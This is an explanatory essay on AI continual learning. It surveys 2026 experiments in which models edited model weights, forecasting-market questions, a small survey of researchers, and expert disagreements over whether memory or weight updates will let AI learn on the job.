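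The newest experiments with weights are at an early stage. In November 2026, MIT researchers reported that GPT-6 Astra had edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit fixed a known bug in a model thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, thought Astra could probably do this only because its training had included earlier experiments in which people did the same.

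Two weeks later, a team from six American universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of them itself. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit, then submit or withdraw it. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started again from the original weights, so the improvements didn't accumulate and the model wasn't yet learning continually. Smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and as of 26 November nobody seemed to have replicated the result, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

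Some specialists would require even more. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that human-level learning requires a system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and learn without overwriting old memories. He didn't consider the Nested Learning proposal a breakthrough. Ali Behrouz, its lead author, said it might be enough for continual learning, but he doubted it. Karpathy guessed that the field was "three or four or five" big papers away.

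Mowshowitz made a clearer claim than Douglas because he named the mechanism. He expected skills and context to be "plenty good enough" without updates to the weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a similar but weaker prediction, that memory-based learning will become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027". This seems likely to come true, and may already have for coding. Whether memory is good enough depends on the job, and the evidence so far doesn't cover months of ordinary office work.

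### Questions on a forecasting site

Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has several questions about continual learning. The most precise is *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* LMArena ranks models by users' votes. To count, a version of a top-ten model must update its weights automatically during or after sessions, build each update on the last, and be available to ordinary users before 2028. Retrieval, long contexts, stored conversations and weekly fine-tuning don't count.

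The probability was 57% in May 2026, up from Manifold's 38% in December 2025. The rise doesn't clearly show that people became more optimistic, because the question's author clarified the rules in between. One change made a YES resolution harder by requiring automatic and cumulative updates, while another made it easier by no longer requiring the learning version itself to be the one on LMArena. The market was also tiny, with 12 traders in May. One of them had placed an order for 10,000 units of play money, when total trading volume was about 18,000. A companion question, apparently about the end of 2026, was at 25% in March with only three traders.

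An older question, Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, stood at 39% in October 2025. Better learning from context counts if it comes from a major new concept, rather than scaling alone, and people can use models that have it.

If Mowshowitz is right, both the 2027 and 2028 questions could resolve NO even though AI learns well on the job, because ordinary improvements in notes and context would not count for either question. The 2028 question could also resolve NO even if the *AI 2027* scenario came true, provided the company did not release its constantly updated model. The probabilities are therefore weak evidence about when AI will be able to learn a job.

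A forecast about continual learning can depend heavily on which methods the question counts as a solution. One commenter in an online discussion gave a 40% chance that the solution would be closer to small weight updates, 30% that it would be closer to database queries, and 30% that the problem would remain unsolved. The same person would therefore answer 40% if the question accepted only weight updates and 70% if it accepted either method.

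### What researchers said when asked

A small survey of AI safety researchers, published in 2026, asked directly about continual learning. Ten people replied, but one didn't want their answers published. The other nine included staff from METR and Redwood Research, doctoral students and an undergraduate. The organisers didn't choose them to represent the field, and described the survey as low-effort.

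Seven of the nine people estimated how likely it was that continual learners would be widespread within three years. Five put it below 50%, including three who put it below 30%. Six people estimated the chance that the first transformative AIs would be continual learners, and four of them put it above 50%. "Transformative" here meant able to do, without human help, the tasks that make up most full-time jobs in the world or earn over half of all wages.

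With only seven people, one changed mind would reduce a majority of five to four. The disagreement among these people, who study the subject, is more informative than the majorities. Their highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart on each of the three forecasting questions.

The word "widespread" also mattered a lot to the answers. One respondent who answered 40% would have said about 65% for working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. A calculation in Patel's August predictions supports this distinction between working prototypes and widespread use. To use its hardware efficiently, a server running a model like DeepSeek V3 has to process more than 2,400 requests at once with the same weights. A large firm might generate that much work for its own version of the model, but a single user with personal weights might need over 100 times as much computing power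 for each request. Big companies could therefore have continual learning for years before most people did.

The answers about transformative AI don't show that respondents think continual learning is necessary. In the formula's first example, AGI arrives with continual learning 30% of the time and without it 10% of the time. So if AGI has arrived, there is a 75% chance that continual learning has too, even though AGI was possible without it. A company would probably give its best system some form of lasting learning whenever it could, simply because it is useful.

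The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied barriers to AGI more generally. *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen et al., 2025) combined a literature review with interviews of experts inside and outside AISI and a workshop for AISI researchers. It identified eight signs of progress against the limits of current AI. According to AISI's October 2025 summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, some of the experts thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning. By AGI they meant AI that could automate most cognitive labour.

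AISI mostly interviewed people who thought that scaling language models would be enough to reach AGI, because it wanted to study barriers in the fairly near future. It warns that the results don't cover the full range of expert opinion. Researchers such as Sutton, who want a different kind of system, would presumably have stressed continual learning more. The view came up even among AISI's interviewees, but the summary doesn't give the number who held it.

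A forecaster can believe in scaling and still think continual learning is necessary, because they may expect existing methods to deliver it. AISI lists larger context windows, better use of them and faster ways of adapting weights as possible routes to learning on the job. Such a forecaster would set the formula's last term to zero but make P(CL by T) high, so their forecast for AGI might hardly change.

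### Disagreements about facts and about words

Patel and Kokotajlo use the same description of what AI must do, so their disagreement is factual. They mainly disagree about whether AI research will become fast enough to fit years of ordinary progress into a few months. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before gives Kokotajlo's view some support, but his forecast date requires a much bigger acceleration.

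Patel and Mowshowitz disagree about a factual question, whether an AI that keeps notes would learn as much on the job as a human. Patel wants the lessons stored in the weights and Mowshowitz is content with skill files, but Patel's 2032 standard can be applied to either method. An employer could compare an AI video editor with a human one after six months in the same job. If the AI had learned as much from its notes as the human had learned, Mowshowitz would be right that skill files are enough, whether or not anyone called that continual learning.

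Other differences are verbal. Suppose two people both think there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2030 and expect the same systems to exist by then. One counts any agent with a useful notes file as a continual learner. For that person, P(CL by T) is practically 100% and AGI without continual learning is hardly imaginable, so continual learning is "necessary". The other counts only weight updates and uses the 60%, 50% and 25% of the first example, so it is "not necessary". No experiment could settle their argument, because they expect the same systems. Some respondents had this problem with the survey's questions. Two thought its definition seemed to exclude a model that writes skills for itself, which the organisers hadn't intended. Another suggested that AI companies might already be much closer to continual learning than the survey assumed, because their agents share so much through code and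 skill files.

The definition of AGI can create the same confusion. Hassabis defines AGI as having the full cognitive range of the human brain, which includes forming lasting memories, so his definition almost requires continual learning. AISI asked its interviewees about automating most cognitive labour, so those who called continual learning essential were predicting what that work will require.
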